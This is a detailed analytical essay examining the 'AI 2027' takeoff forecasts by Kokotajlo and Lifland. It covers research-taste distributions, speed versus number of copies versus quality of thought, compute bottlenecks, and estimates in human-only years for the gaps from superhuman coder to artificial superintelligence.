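Kokotajlo and Lifland start their argument from the variation among people. The median researcher at a leading company is far better than the typical AI researcher, who is far better than the average person, who could hardly do AI research at all. The distribution of skill appears to be heavy-tailed, meaning a few people are far above the rest. If humans were close to a ceiling on research skill, we would expect the best researchers to bunch together just below it, but Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign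 of this.

The forecasters guess how far the range extends using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the unseen part of something is about as large as the part already seen. They apply it loosely and speculate that the best possible human researcher is about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their more ordinary peers. If so, among the people of a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have perhaps ten times the research taste of the best person alive, which is roughly the level of a SIAR. AI developers could go further, because they can vary things that human biology holds nearly fixed, such as brain size and how the brain learns.

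Kokotajlo and Lifland call this "highly speculative" and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until it is too deep to walk, then wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. They are confident only that the upper limit of skill probably isn't exactly the level of the best person so far. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that anyone could be ten times better.

The thousand-Earths figure is hard to reconcile with the lognormal curve that the forecasters use elsewhere. Suppose the best researcher in a pool of 1,000 is 3.25 times as good as the median. On a lognormal curve, the best researcher in a pool a thousand times larger would be only about 1.9 times as good as that person. In a pool a million times larger, the best would be about 3 times as good as that same person. The gains would be smaller still if the starting point were the best of today's whole population,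 which is a much larger pool than 1,000.

A power law, a distribution with a much heavier tail, can match the same ratio of 3.25. Under a power law, a thousand Earths would produce someone 3.7 times as good and a million Earths someone 14 times as good, so ten times would be reasonable for a pool between those sizes. A single top-to-median ratio cannot distinguish the two curves. The survey's test result was 1, whereas a power law would have made it about 1.1 to 1.3. This is slight evidence against the power law, but the survey's twelve answers are too few to settle such a small difference.

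The choice of curve matters even more under the December definition, which fixes how rare a SIAR would be among imaginary humans. A one-in-10<sup>20</sup> researcher is 10.6 times as good as the top researcher on the lognormal curve, but about 1,700 times as good on the power law.

Hiring cutoffs can cause a milder version of this problem even if skill across the whole field is lognormal. If a company of 1,000 hires only from the field's top 1%, its staff all come from the upper tail, where skill is distributed differently than in the field as a whole. With a ratio of 3.25 inside the company, the December procedure would then require a SIAR to be about 46 times as good as the top researcher. The forecasters avoid these results by assuming that skill within the company is lognormal, a convenient assumption that they have barely tested.

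A lognormal curve that fits every living researcher might not hold at 9.3 standard deviations. At a ratio of 3.7, the curve implies that such a researcher has about 50 times the taste of the median, and nobody has ever observed a researcher near that level. The forecasters' model includes an upper limit on taste, which is also a guess, so the gains eventually shrink. But the forecasters regard steady multiplication as a good approximation around the human range.

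Davidson and Houlden also argue that there is room above human level, but they do so by comparing how efficiently AIs and people learn. They estimate that if training the first system able to automate AI research took 10<sup>28</sup> operations, training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and could improve further after that. This is better evidence that software can keep improving, because the human brain already shows that the first 10,000-fold gain is physically possible. It also doesn't depend on the shape of the tail of the skill distribution or on researchers' opinions of their colleagues. But it concerns the compute needed for training, and a company could learn to train a human-level researcher with far less compute without learning how to build one with ten times the research taste.

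### One number for many skills

Researchers differ in what they are good at as well as in how good they are. Epoch AI points out that some are good at coordinating large numbers of chips, some at research engineering and some at inventing algorithms. If a researcher's value is the product of many such skills, it will tend to follow a lognormal distribution, which gives the forecasters' curve some theoretical support.

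AIs may not have these skills in the same proportions as humans, though. If two skills simply multiplied, an AI that was 100 times better than the top researcher at one and ten times worse at the other would be ten times better overall. It would score about as high as a SIAR whose skills were all moderately superhuman, but it could get stuck on any project that depended on its weak skill. The gap between median and top researchers is a poor guide to such an AI, because the forecasters estimated it from people whose strengths and weaknesses are much less extreme.

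The forecasters partly address this problem by treating coding and research taste separately, but they still represent taste as a single number, even though it has several components. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste in language models, describes "choosing how to climb the mountain" as only one kind of taste. Someone who is good at picking important problems may be bad at designing experiments to solve them.

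Recent attempts to place AI on the human part of the scale have given different answers. Lifland and colleagues restricted their model to runs that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution to progress at Anthropic. In the median case, AI's research taste in September 2026 equalled that of a median researcher, which would leave one gap to SAR and three to SIAR. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research had put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with expert humans on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. But *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that AI models were worse than experienced researchers at judging which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, agreed with the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

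Other researchers initially agreed with the human answers just 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This was before the researchers discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. Some experts may still have much better taste than others, since they could be right far more often. But such low agreement makes it harder to believe that eight people could estimate the ratio between the best and the median with any precision.

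The AI Futures Project admits that many of its inputs are intuitive guesses and invites critics to substitute their own. Its stronger defence is that the alternatives are worse. Davidson and Houlden convert improvements in AI's abilities into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel, which the AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit than research taste. This objection is reasonable for large gains in skill, because perhaps no number of average researchers could do what one exceptional researcher can.

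## Speed, number of copies and quality of thought

Whether a crowd of average researchers could replace one exceptional researcher depends on how one mind, or a group of minds, can be better than another. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways, which are thinking faster, having more minds work together, and thinking better. The 2025 milestones combine all three, so it is hard to say which milestone first counts as superintelligence.

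### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. The simplest example is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

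A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. Existing systems include companies, universities and humanity as a whole, and Bostrom says that a 50% rise in world population would not come close to meeting this standard. His main example is "MegaEarth", a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

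Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that the idea is murky, since nobody has experience of such a mind, and explains it by comparison with animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than humans do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, but none of them can do science. Part of the human advantage must therefore come from particular features of the brain, rather than from computing power or teamwork. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above humans as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. It might have talents that people lack entirely, much as people with congenital amusia can't recognise a simple tune but think normally in most other ways.

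Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. This claim is limited, because it also applies to present-day humans if they ever manage to build a superintelligence, and it leaves out how long the process takes. Bostrom adds that any of the three would get to the others faster than we could get to any of them. Takeoff forecasts are attempts to estimate how much faster. In a software intelligence explosion, AIs of roughly human quality use their speed and numbers to produce AIs of higher quality.

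Bostrom sees no definite ranking of speed, number of copies and quality by "direct reach", meaning what a system can do without first building something better. Speed helps most with long chains of reasoning where each step depends on the last, and numbers help most when a problem can be divided into parts that can be checked separately. Quality is in some vague sense the most powerful, because some problems may be beyond any number of human-level minds. For example, Bostrom doubts that an office full of hack writers could have produced *In Search of Lost Time*.

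### Is a fast human-level researcher superintelligent?

In Bostrom's terms, the April 2025 version of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) combines the quality of the best humans with 30 times the speed and numbers. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) then raises the quality.

A single SAR agent is not a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a 30-fold speedup is only about one and a half orders of magnitude. Even so, it would complete a 40-year career in 16 months, and an overnight wait for an email reply would be equivalent to about two weeks of working time. Tens of thousands of these agents might outperform every existing organisation at AI research, but a collective superintelligence has to outperform them across many fields, and SAR's definition covers only AI research.

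In the AXRP interview, Lifland described superintelligence as being much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Whether speed can meet that standard, even within a single field, depends on what "better" means. The faster researcher would finish much more good research in a given time, but if neither had a deadline, their best work would be equally good.

If speed counts towards superintelligence, AI research reaches it when SAR arrives, and the size of the gap between median and top researchers doesn't affect the date. If speed doesn't count, the date depends on how long AIs take to become perhaps ten times as good as the best human. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, this choice moves the date by only four months, from July to November 2027. But their 80% range extends to 2034 for SIAR and only to March 2028 for SAR, so the date is much more uncertain if superintelligence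 requires higher quality.

It seems clearer to keep the word for quality and to state speed and numbers separately. A 30-fold speedup makes an AI superhuman at work that people could do with enough time, but leaves it no better at work that people couldn't do at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a good example of the second kind: the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the top chess programs. (Carlsen could in principle work through a program's calculations by hand, but then the program would be supplying the skill.)

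Even a SIAR may fall short of Bostrom's idea of quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland speculate that a thousand or a million Earths would contain a human that good. If so, a SIAR is an extraordinary genius rather than something as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. They expect that larger difference to appear later, when AIs make discoveries that human civilisation never could have made. Their measure of how much AI speeds up research then stops working, because humans alone would need infinite time to make the same discoveries.

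### From chips to researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how large an SAR workforce could be in 2027. They assumed the leading company would have computing power equal to 10 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024, and would use 5% of it to run AI researchers. That share, equal to 500,000 H100s, would run 200,000 copies of the model, each producing about 400 tokens (about 300 English words) a second.

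Human thinking has no agreed speed in words. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to *AI 2027*, equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second. On that basis, each of the 200,000 copies would think 30 times as fast as a human.

Kokotajlo and Lifland treat these copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents that each finish tasks 30 times faster than the best humans, which gives the labour of 1.5 million top researchers. They don't derive the ratio of four copies per agent, but they note in a footnote that an agent may use several copies at once, for example to make many attempts in parallel. The 50,000 agents are about 30 times the company's projected human research staff, which implies a staff of about 1,700.

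The weakest step is inferring task speed from thinking speed. An AI that generates 400 tokens a second but needs ten times as many words as an expert to solve a problem would finish only three times faster than the expert. Running four copies may improve the answers, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the chain of reasoning behind each one.

The company could also choose a different mix of speed and numbers. To produce each token, a chip has to read the whole model from memory, and it can serve many copies with one reading. Serving more copies at once is therefore efficient, but each copy also needs memory for its own work, and reading all of that slows everyone down. Dean worked out two extremes for 1,000 of the specialised chips that the forecast expects in 2027:

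| Setup | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making each copy 30 times faster means running 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. A company would make this trade only if faster thinking were worth much more than additional thinking.

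Dean guessed that companies would value speed and number of copies about equally through 2027 and then lean towards speed, because extra copies would add less and less. For the quarter in which SAR arrives, Dean projected 500,000 copies running at 360 tokens a second, more than twice the total output that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed. Both figures come from supplements to the same scenario, but the gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty about what the labour would achieve.

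### Waiting for experiments

By Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate, multiplying labour by 900 speeds up research far less than 900-fold. They first imagine speeding up every employee 30 times while the supply of chips stays the same. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of thought, and a training run that takes a week feels like seven months. If researchers with a tenth of their usual compute progress at a fraction $f$ of their usual speed, extending that relationship to a 30-fold cut gives an overall speedup of

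$$M = 30 \times f^{\log_{10} 30}$$

An informal poll of six AI safety researchers gave a median of 0.6 for $f$. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a lower value, 0.4, because work at leading companies uses more compute. They report a speedup of 7, although their formula gives 7.75. The poll's median would make it 14, and its lowest answer, 0.2, would make it 2.8. If progress were proportional to compute, $f$ would be 0.1 and thinking faster would not help.

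They then guess that 30 times as many researchers would add another factor of 3, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6. The extra researchers could check each design for mistakes, watch experiments and stop the unpromising ones early, and work on theory and other topics that need little compute. But they couldn't all run their own experiments. Dean's forecast gives the company about 3.4 million H100-equivalents for experiments in the third quarter of 2027. Spread over 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed, that is about 2 chips per agent for each hour of human-equivalent work, compared with 10 per employee in Dean's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Dean expects the company to use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, because running more would leave less for experiments.

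Sceptics go further, according to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. They accept that smarter researchers might use scarce compute more efficiently, but argue that an intelligence explosion then can't begin until AIs are already smarter than human researchers. On this view, speed and numbers could not start one without better quality of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply otherwise, with a factor of 21 from speed and numbers alone. But most of that factor comes from the value of $f$, and a poll of six people can't rule out the sceptics' view.

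Speed and number of copies also have different effects. Suppose a proof needs 20 insights, each of which depends on the last and takes a mathematician a month. One mathematician working 30 times faster finishes in 20 days. Thirty mathematicians at normal speed may still need most of the 20 months, because they can't work on the insights in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well and without the overhead of communication. The post says groups might have an advantage because their members have different knowledge and approaches, but that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

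A commenter on the same post doubted that MegaEarth's geniuses would achieve much. By the commenter's count, important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. The commenter blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't read or use most of what other scientists produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment had been much harder than the one before. AIs might largely escape the organisational problem, since they can read far more than people and share results quickly, but the lack of easy discoveries would affect them just as much.

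### Copies with the same blind spots

A company's human researchers make different mistakes, so one can often see what another has missed. Copies of a single AI are much less able to catch each other's mistakes. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that the loss of diversity would multiply the speed of SAR research by 0.25 to 0.95 (the lower figure is 0.28 in one place). The midpoint on a log scale is about 0.5.

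This almost cancels the 2.5-fold gain they expect from having only top researchers, leaving a factor of about 1.2. At the pessimistic end of the range, a company of identical geniuses would do worse than one with the same number of ordinary, varied researchers working at the same speed. Expertise in many specialities helps, but an AI with it can still overlook the same idea every time.

For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the same factor at 0.8 to 1. These coders can still ask humans for a fresh look, but an SAR workforce may have no humans able to help.

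A single multiplier may also be the wrong way to represent the problem. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of solving any problem outside the AI's blind spots and no chance of solving one inside them. If a fraction $b$ of problems fall in the blind spots, the chance that at least one of $n$ copies solves a given problem is

$$P = (1-b)\left(1 - 0.99^n\right)$$

With no blind spots, 100 copies have a 63% chance of succeeding and 1,000 are almost certain to. If 30% of problems fall in the blind spots, 100 copies have a 44% chance, 1,000 have a 70% chance, and adding a million more makes no difference. Shared blind spots lower the chance of success only a little when there are few copies and by more as the number grows, which matters for a forecast with 200,000 of them.

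A company could give copies different instructions, or mix models trained in different ways. Different instructions take little compute, but they can only draw out approaches the model is already capable of. Training several top models takes compute that the company could have used to train one better model.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used AI agents to solve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the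 first agents started. Work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents.

Those figures allow a rough comparison with the workforce that Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined for 2027:

| | SAR workforce in *AI 2027* | Navier–Stokes effort |
|---|---|---|
| Copies or agents running at once | 200,000 | About 10,000 |
| Average tokens per second, each | 400 | About 41 |
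| Tokens per second, total | 80 million | About 410,000 |

The imagined workforce would produce 130 billion tokens in 27 minutes. OpenAI's agents averaged only about three times human thinking speed by Dean's measure. This understates how fast they could think, because some joined late and the agents spent part of their time running code. The effort is therefore mainly an example of using many copies. It was also affordable. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the company's best released model at the time.

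To address the diversity problem, OpenAI gave separate groups different versions of the question and encouraged them to try different approaches. Two versions asked for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and two asked for a disproof. Later, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The winning group had received this help, but OpenAI doesn't report how a group without it would have done, so it's unclear how much the variety contributed.

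It is also unclear how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI used a new internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a further-trained version partway through. One result suggests that the model's quality mattered a lot. Nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with at most 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI then gave the Euler solution to the agents working on the larger problem. To separate the effect of quality from that of numbers, OpenAI would have to run 10,000 agents on the older model, or run a few agents on the new one for much longer.

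People also made some of the most important decisions, including what to work on, which is a large part of research taste. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. After seeing the Euler result, OpenAI's staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems.

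The source of the idea is also disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies this and says neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before it was released. But it also says it began after hearing a rumour that two of these prize problems had been solved, and knowing that a problem is probably within reach makes it much easier to justify spending millions of dollars on it.

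Mathematics also suits large groups of AI copies unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof. If a company runs 10,000 attempts at a proof, only one needs to succeed, and the company can identify which one did. The company has no comparable way to pick the best of 10,000 proposed AI experiments, and it can't run them all.

The proof settles a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations, but it doesn't show that any one agent was a better mathematician than the best humans. The 880,000 agent-hours equal 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, or about 1,300 years if each agent thought three times as fast as a person. No team of top mathematicians has ever put that much coordinated effort into the problem, so there is no human result to compare the proof with.

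## Measuring the gaps in years of human-only research

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the gap between two milestones as the number of years a company's human researchers would need to get from the first to the second on their own. They assume the company has just built an AI at the first milestone but can't use it for research. The number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same, so the company can't train the next AI with more computing operations than the last one took, and all the progress has to come from better software.

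A human-only year is a year of work by the whole company. The forecast implies a staff of about 1,700 in 2027, so a gap of 19 years would take roughly 32,000 person-years.

The ban on AI help is partial. The researchers can run experiments on AIs, and AIs can play a "static role" in training, such as generating synthetic data, but AIs can't improve the training process or help choose, code or run experiments. The boundary is unclear because an AI that writes and grades practice problems for its successor is both producing data and doing work that people would otherwise have to do. One of the forecasters, commenting on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay criticising the forecast, was unsure whether they had been right to leave synthetic data out of the speedup they credit to AI.

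Lifland explained on AXRP why the forecasters estimate human-only time and AI's speedup separately. As software improves, good ideas get harder to find for both humans and AIs. If both start from the same point, the forecasters can compare "like to like" and divide the human time by the speedup.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion forecast, measured the distance to a superhuman coder (SC) in months of progress at the 2024 rate, a unit that includes growth in compute. Lifland and Jurkovic originally assumed that AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of software progress, even after researchers had used up the easy ideas. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model to account better for diminishing returns, and Lifland's median date for the SC became 13 months later in one version and 8 months later in the other.

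People also have some experience to draw on when estimating human-only time. Many researchers have seen a company spend years fixing a weakness in its AI, but nobody has seen 50,000 AIs doing research. Lifland still considers the human-only estimates the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask people about them. The forecasters surveyed researchers about speedups, but the human-only years came from Kokotajlo's ideas, which Lifland extrapolated to the later milestones. The AI Futures Project stopped estimating each gap separately in its December 2025 model.

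### From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four cases for the first gap, depending on what the SC would lack.

| What separates the SC from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Probability | Human-only time (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Skills that take no more compute to train than the SC did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
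| Skills that take more compute to train | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| An unsolved scientific problem | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

In the first case, what the AI learned as a coder carries over to research, and the first SC is already an SAR or very close to one.

The next two cases assume that the SC practised in the wrong training environments, the simulated tasks in which an AI gets a reward for success. The researchers would have to build new ones. For example, an AI managing a team of SCs might have to replicate a paper or predict the result of an experiment before it runs. It might also have to predict the best breakthroughs of the past six months without having seen any data from that period.

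Such tasks are hard to grade. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that some coding tasks are also hard to grade, since no simple test shows whether a program does what the scientist in charge intended. They assume the company has already built an SC, so whatever solved the problem for coding might work again "with a bit of extra tinkering".

If the new environments need no more compute than the old ones, the main job is to design, build and test them, which is the basis for the 2-year estimate. But a large research project might involve big teams of agents working for what would feel like years, compared with months for the SC's coding projects. Training on these projects could take far more compute than the company has, in which case the researchers would first need to find more efficient algorithms.

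The estimate of about 5 years for this seems reasonable. *GATE* cites a pace of software progress that would cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 13 to 100 in five years. If training compute rises in proportion to a project's length and the size of the team, a 13-fold reduction would allow for projects 12 times as long. A 100-fold reduction would also allow for teams 8 times as large. However, the companies that set that pace were adding staff and chips throughout, so a company with fixed resources would probably be slower.

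In the fourth case, better training environments aren't enough. For instance, research may require an AI to learn from very little data, and the SC's architecture and training algorithm might not allow that. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a problem of this kind to take years but not decades. They cite game-playing AI, which they say took about a decade to go from AlphaGo to the much more data-efficient EfficientZero. The two systems appeared in 2016 and 2021, which seems to strengthen their example, but staff and compute were also growing fast in that period.

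The forecast adds that most barriers that could block an SAR in 2027 would also have blocked the SC. Because it assumes an SC in March 2027, it already excludes many scenarios where AI progress is hard.

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the four cases as a 15% chance of zero years and otherwise a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 years and an 80% range of 1.5 to 10. Combining the three nonzero cases directly gives nearly the same median but a range of about 1.4 to 13 years, so their summary leaves out some of the slow outcomes. They are also inconsistent about these outcomes, later giving the 90th percentile as 20 years. Including the 15% chance of zero lowers the overall median to about 3.4 years.

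The size of this gap also depends on how much research taste the first SC has, and the supplements to *AI 2027* give different estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at the 25th percentile of the company's researchers. Lifland and Jurkovic put it at the 50th percentile or higher, and a footnote to their forecast gives roughly the 80th, with a 20% chance that the SC already matches the best researcher. If the top researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, an SC at the 25th percentile has to make up 3.8 standard deviations, while one at the 80th has to make up 2.2, about 40% less.

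### From superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher

For the second gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a formula based on diminishing returns. They assumed that every doubling of the total research ever done multiplies AI's research skill by the same factor. A fixed human staff adds the same amount of research each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If a field has 10 years of work behind it, the next three doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years.

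Let $E$ be the total research effort so far, in years, and $V$ the value of the AI's research labour. The assumption is then

$$V = cE^{\,r}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $r$ is the returns parameter, the number of doublings in $V$ from each doubling of $E$. If $r$ is 2, doubling the total effort makes the AI's labour four times as valuable.

The value of $r$ matters most once AIs do the research. Each doubling of $E$ needs twice as much work as the last. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling also more than doubles the value of the AIs' labour, so they finish the next one sooner and progress accelerates.

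The calculation starts from an automated median researcher, an AI whose labour is worth as much as that of the company's median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, will have gone into AI by that point. Suppose humans would then need another $x$ years to reach SAR. Total effort grows from 10 to $10 + x$, which is a factor of

$$g = \frac{10+x}{10}$$

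This takes the AI across one median-to-top gap. Every such gap multiplies skill by the same amount, so each one requires total effort to grow by the same factor $g$. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is two gaps beyond SAR, which means total effort has to grow by $g$ twice, from $10 + x$ to $(10 + x)g^2$. Subtracting the effort already spent gives the human-only time from SAR to SIAR:

$$T = (10+x)\left(\frac{10+x}{10}\right)^2 - (10+x)$$

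Kokotajlo and Lifland work through two cases:

| | $x = 5$ | $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort at automated median researcher | 10 years | 10 years |
| Total effort at SAR | 15 years | 20 years |
| Growth in effort per gap ($g$) | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Total effort at SIAR | 33.75 years | 80 years |
| Human-only time from SAR to SIAR | About 19 years | 60 years |
| Implied $r$ | About 4 | About 2.3 |

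The formula for $T$ includes neither $r$ nor the skill ratio between top and median researchers. It doesn't need them, because $x$ already gives the size of one gap in years. To work out $r$, the forecasters also need to know how much skill improves over that gap. They use a factor of about 5, so

$$r = \frac{\log 5}{\log g}$$

A fivefold improvement is 2.3 doublings. When $x$ is 5, total effort grows by 0.58 of a doubling, so $r$ is 2.3 divided by 0.58, or about 4. When $x$ is 10, total effort doubles once, so $r$ is 2.3.

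The factor of 5 is rough. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute it to their survey, but the survey's medians were 6.25 for all skills and 3.25 for research taste, which would give an $r$ of 4.5 or 2.9, respectively, when $x$ is 5. The AI Futures Project later said it had "crudely estimated" $r$, and that the model had used 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another.

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5 years as the median for $x$ by adding one year to the 4 years from SC to SAR. An AI could become as valuable as a median researcher shortly before it qualified as an SC, because excellent coding would make up for below-average taste. They guess that this would happen up to three calendar months earlier, which they convert to as much as three human-only years. The conversion looks wrong, since three months at five times human speed is only 1.25 years. It makes little difference to the median, because they added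 only one year.

Their 80% range for $x$ was 1 to 25 years. For those two values, the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years. The forecasters' simulation gave nearly the same range, 2.3 to 380 years, with a median of 19. The range widens so much because $T$ depends on the cube of $10 + x$.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that $r$ should fall as software approaches its limits, but they keep it constant because they expect the change to be small "on short timescales". This isn't convincing, because $r$ depends on how much of the possible progress researchers have already made. AIs might cross the gap in a few months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a SIAR is about ten times as good as an SAR. If $r$ fell from 4 to 3 at SAR, the human-only gap would be 29 years instead of 19.

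### A second opinion from FutureSearch

Kokotajlo and Lifland also collected estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Only one of the estimates for these gaps is in years of human-only research, and the others are calendar times that already account for AI's help.

| Estimate (median and 80% range) | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SAR to SIAR, human-only | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 years (1.75 to 27), three forecasters |
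| SAR to SIAR, calendar time | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) | 1 year (0.1 to 2.1), three forecasters |
| SC to SAR, calendar time | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 years (0 to 2.1), four forecasters |

Compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland, FutureSearch's forecasters thought humans alone would need less time to get from SAR to SIAR, but they expected the step to take about three times as long in calendar time. They must therefore have expected AI to speed up the research much less. Dividing the median human-only time by the median calendar time gives a speedup of about 12 for FutureSearch and 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland, though these figures are rough because a ratio of medians need not equal the median ratio. Calendar estimates alone would not have shown these two disagreements, which shift the calendar time in opposite directions.

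FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) explains that its forecasters had expected the superhuman coder later than the *AI 2027* team did because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives at the leading companies and government intervention. If they reasoned similarly about the later milestones, some of the extra calendar time has nothing to do with how well AIs do research, since a government could delay a project without making its problems any harder.

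FutureSearch's human-only range is also much narrower, ending at 27 years instead of 380. Part of the reason may be that its forecasters assumed SAR would arrive in 2027, which rules out scenarios where the step from SC to SAR is very slow. In the simulation by Kokotajlo and Lifland, a slow first step usually goes with a large $x$, so the same assumption would lower their upper figure. But a gap of 27 years corresponds to an $x$ of 6.3, only slightly above their median of 5. FutureSearch's forecasters seem to have been far more confident that research wouldn't stall.

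These estimates only weakly support the original ones. There were just three forecasters, and FutureSearch says its team listened to Kokotajlo and Lifland explain their models for the superhuman coder, then studied and adapted them. Forecasters who start with the same framework may well end up within a factor of two of each other even if the framework is wrong.

### From superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence

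Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the last gap, from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI), in jumps, each equal to the distance from SAR to SIAR. ASI requires a larger lead in AI research, which they counted as a bit less than one jump. They counted extending the AI's skills to every other field as another half jump.

That came to about 1.25 jumps, which they raised to 1.5 "due to the expectation that r will be increasing". They probably meant "decreasing", because they expect $r$ to fall elsewhere in the forecast, and a rising $r$ would shrink the gap by making each doubling of effort achieve more.

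The calculation has the same structure as before. One jump multiplies total effort by $g^2$, so $J$ jumps multiply it by $g^{2J}$, and the human-only time is

$$T_{\text{ASI}} = E_{\text{SIAR}}\left(g^{2J} - 1\right)$$

where $E_{\text{SIAR}}$ is the total effort at SIAR. When $x$ is 5 and $J$ is 1.5, total effort grows about 3.4-fold, from 33.75 years to 114, so the gap is 80 years. The simulation, which drew both $x$ and $J$ at random, gave a median of 95.

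*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds up the medians for all the steps and gets well over a century, though it notes that adding medians isn't strictly valid. It reports being unable to make sense of the argument for this last gap. Its broader complaint is that the model consists of many intuitive leaps, mostly made one after another, so confidence in the final result should be much lower than in any single step.

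The three estimates depend on one another. The 4 years from SC to SAR largely determine $x$, which determines the 19 years from SAR to SIAR, and both affect the 95 years from SIAR to ASI. If Kokotajlo and Lifland were too optimistic about the first gap, their estimates for the other two are also too low.

The critic also thought the forecast was vulnerable to Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. One of the forecasters replied that this was a reasonable criticism to the extent that they had made their timelines by something like planning, and that they probably had a bias to correct for. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first gap in much the same way, by imagining the remaining work and guessing how long it would take.

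The 80% range for the last gap is 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. Much of that width comes from the range for $J$, which is 0.3 to 7.5 jumps. At the upper end, 7.5 jumps equal 15 median-to-top gaps. If each gap is a 3.25-fold difference in skill, an ASI would have to be nearly 50 million times as good at research as a SIAR. Humans would need about 15,000 years to get there even if $x$ were only 5, and much longer if $x$ were larger.

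Kokotajlo and Lifland say the million-year figure is "probably too high", but that software progress could conceivably slow down dramatically before ASI if the company never got more compute. That is a fair reply, since nobody can meaningfully distinguish 15,000 years of research from a million, and both mean the company would need more chips. But on that reading, the model gives at least a 10% chance that better software alone would be practically useless to human researchers at this stage, and the median of 95 years doesn't convey that.

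### If humans could never get there

Kokotajlo and Lifland think there are some discoveries that only AIs could ever make. If reaching a milestone depends on one of them, the gap in years of human-only research is infinite.

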